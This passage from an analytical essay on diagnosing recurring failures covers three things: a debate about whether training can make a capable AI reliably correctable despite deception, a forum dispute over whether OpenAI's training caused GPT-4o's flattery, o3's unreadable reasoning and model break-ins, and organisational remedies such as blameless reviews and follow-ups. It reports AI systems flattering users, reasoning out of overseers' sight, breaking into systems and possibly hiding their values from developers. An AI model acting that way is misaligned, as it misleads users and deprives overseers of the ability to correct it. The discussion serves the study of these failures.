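The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also states limits. It says that lessons from one model are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may restrict a risky model to trusted users or a controlled setting. The argument is strong for failures that users notice and can survive, such as talk of goblins. It is much weaker for harm that pleases users or takes years to appear, because users won't complain about such harm even if the product is released more slowly.

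Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, defends a narrower claim about a hypothetical system as capable as a large team of very clever people. The system is trained to accept correction, and specialists who can read its reasoning and slow it down try to improve it step by step until it does so reliably. Harms gives a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability ruins the attempt, 50% that deception does and 70% that confusion about the goal does. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms thinks building such a system would be reckless, but doesn't accept that failure is certain.

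Wentworth replied that training can reward a system for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, but can't reward it for actually doing so. Harms compared this with testing a student's algebra. The student might pass any single test without knowing algebra, but harder questions, essays and a test taken alone in a room each add evidence. Wentworth argued that people who rely on such indirect measurements are usually wrong about what they are measuring, and that the fields that make progress have some outside check, such as customers who can recognise a bad product.

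Both are partly right about ordinary AI products. Testing a fix with a new measure that wasn't used to make it adds evidence. Researchers found gender bias this way in word embeddings that had supposedly been corrected. But several tests with the same weakness add little evidence, and a team can't always tell that they share one.

### A dispute over one cause for three failures

In July 2026, after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the forum essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributed the break-in and two earlier failures to a single cause. The earlier failures were GPT-4o's flattery and o3's strange private reasoning, which contained phrases such as "parted illusions". According to the essay, OpenAI kept training its models to show the surface behaviour it wanted and ignored the values they were learning. Anthropic, which tries harder to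 give its models good values, had supposedly avoided failures on this scale.

The author later added a note midway through the essay, admitting that a prediction that Claude was better in this respect had failed and telling readers to "discount everything accordingly". The note gives no details, but Anthropic had begun disclosing its own models' break-ins on July 30. This admission was more informative than the original list, because any company's failures can seem to share a cause if nobody checks its competitors.

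Commenters also disputed the evidence about o3. The essay guessed that OpenAI had punished the model for reasoning openly about cheating, and that this taught it to reason in a way nobody could read. One commenter replied that OpenAI had known about this danger before it trained o3, and cited a researcher who had seen the model's reasoning at several stages of training. The researcher thought the most likely cause was a stage in which the model learned from written examples. If the researcher is right, two of the three failures might still share a cause, but the third would need another explanation.

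Another commenter thought OpenAI's methods were probably somewhat worse than Anthropic's, but gave reasons why its failures would be better known even if they weren't. OpenAI had been in the lead longest, so it met new problems first, and it had the most users and press coverage. Suppose two chatbots each harm one in a million of their weekly users. The one with 800 million users harms 800 people a week, and the one with 8 million harms eight. Reporters will probably find the first chatbot's victims and may never hear of the second's.

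Three well-known failures aren't enough to show which explanation is right. Outsiders would need failure rates per use for several companies and records of how each model was trained. OpenAI has its own records, but even a developer can't yet identify most causes by examining a model's internals. One commenter wrote that researchers can use a model's internals to explain a particular failure in readable terms, but have no comparable tools for watching how training spreads a behaviour.

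The diagnosis matters because the essay based a remedy on it. The essay proposed giving models good values early and teaching them to protect those values during later training. Critics objected that if the early values were slightly wrong, the model would protect the wrong ones and hide them from its developers, which would make the remedy a deepening fix. One critic preferred a model that failed visibly, because its developers could correct it.

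### Remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers and safety specialists have proposed several changes to how organisations choose fixes. The evidence for these changes is mostly indirect. It shows that a change addresses a real obstacle, but seldom that fewer failures recur.

In a blameless review, people try to learn what those involved knew and why their actions seemed reasonable, rather than find someone to punish. The "liars' club" shows why this could help, as does the nurse who reported another unit's mistake to its manager and began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone into trouble. Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers admit their own errors and invite staff to raise concerns. But people who feel safe may still lack the time to investigate, and they stop reporting if nothing changes. One nurse said her colleagues used to suggest improvements, but "now no one bothers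 trying". Blameless reviews are also poorly suited to deliberate concealment, which was part of Robodebt.

Time and attention from managers may matter at least as much. Tucker and Edmondson observed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were on the ward. They estimated that workarounds cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time, which would pay for some of that time from managers. They didn't test whether hospitals that followed their advice had fewer failures.

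A team that has to repair a failure has a reason to find a cause that is easy to fix, and hospital investigators often settled on convenient causes. Having a separate team diagnose the failure would remove that incentive, but that team would know the product less well. It would also add a handover, and most of the nurses' problems began with information or supplies that didn't reach them. A reasonable compromise is to let the product team propose a cause and have somebody from another team try to disprove it before the repair begins.

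Outside investigators have a better record of finding what insiders missed or withheld. The NTSB identified the remote assistant's wrong answer in one of Waymo's school bus violations, and the Royal Commission exposed the legal doubts about Robodebt. The Ombudsman was also independent but didn't have the key legal advice, so independence helps little without access to documents, logs and staff. These investigations are slow and expensive, so they suit serious or repeated failures.

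Setting a follow-up date for every fix takes the least effort of these remedies and is the easiest to justify. If a check takes two hours, a team that makes 50 fixes a year would spend 100 hours a year on checks. The check has to measure the failure again, whereas the Ombudsman's 2019 follow-up on Robodebt mainly checked whether the department had carried out the recommendations. On the hospitals' scale, a date in somebody's calendar is a weak action. It becomes stronger if the bug-tracking software reopens the case automatically and keeps it open until someone records a new measurement.

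Follow-ups could also change what managers reward. Managers easily notice an engineer who rescues the product every month, but one who removes the cause of a fault normally has nothing to show for it. If follow-ups record that the fault returned six times after patches and never after the repair, the engineer who repaired it has some evidence to bring to a pay review.

A large AI company could test these remedies by randomly assigning half of its significant failures to a separate diagnosis or a compulsory follow-up and handling the rest as usual. People who don't know which failures got the remedy would then count how many in each group recur within six months. If 20% of failures normally recur and the remedy cuts this to 10%, about 200 failures in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
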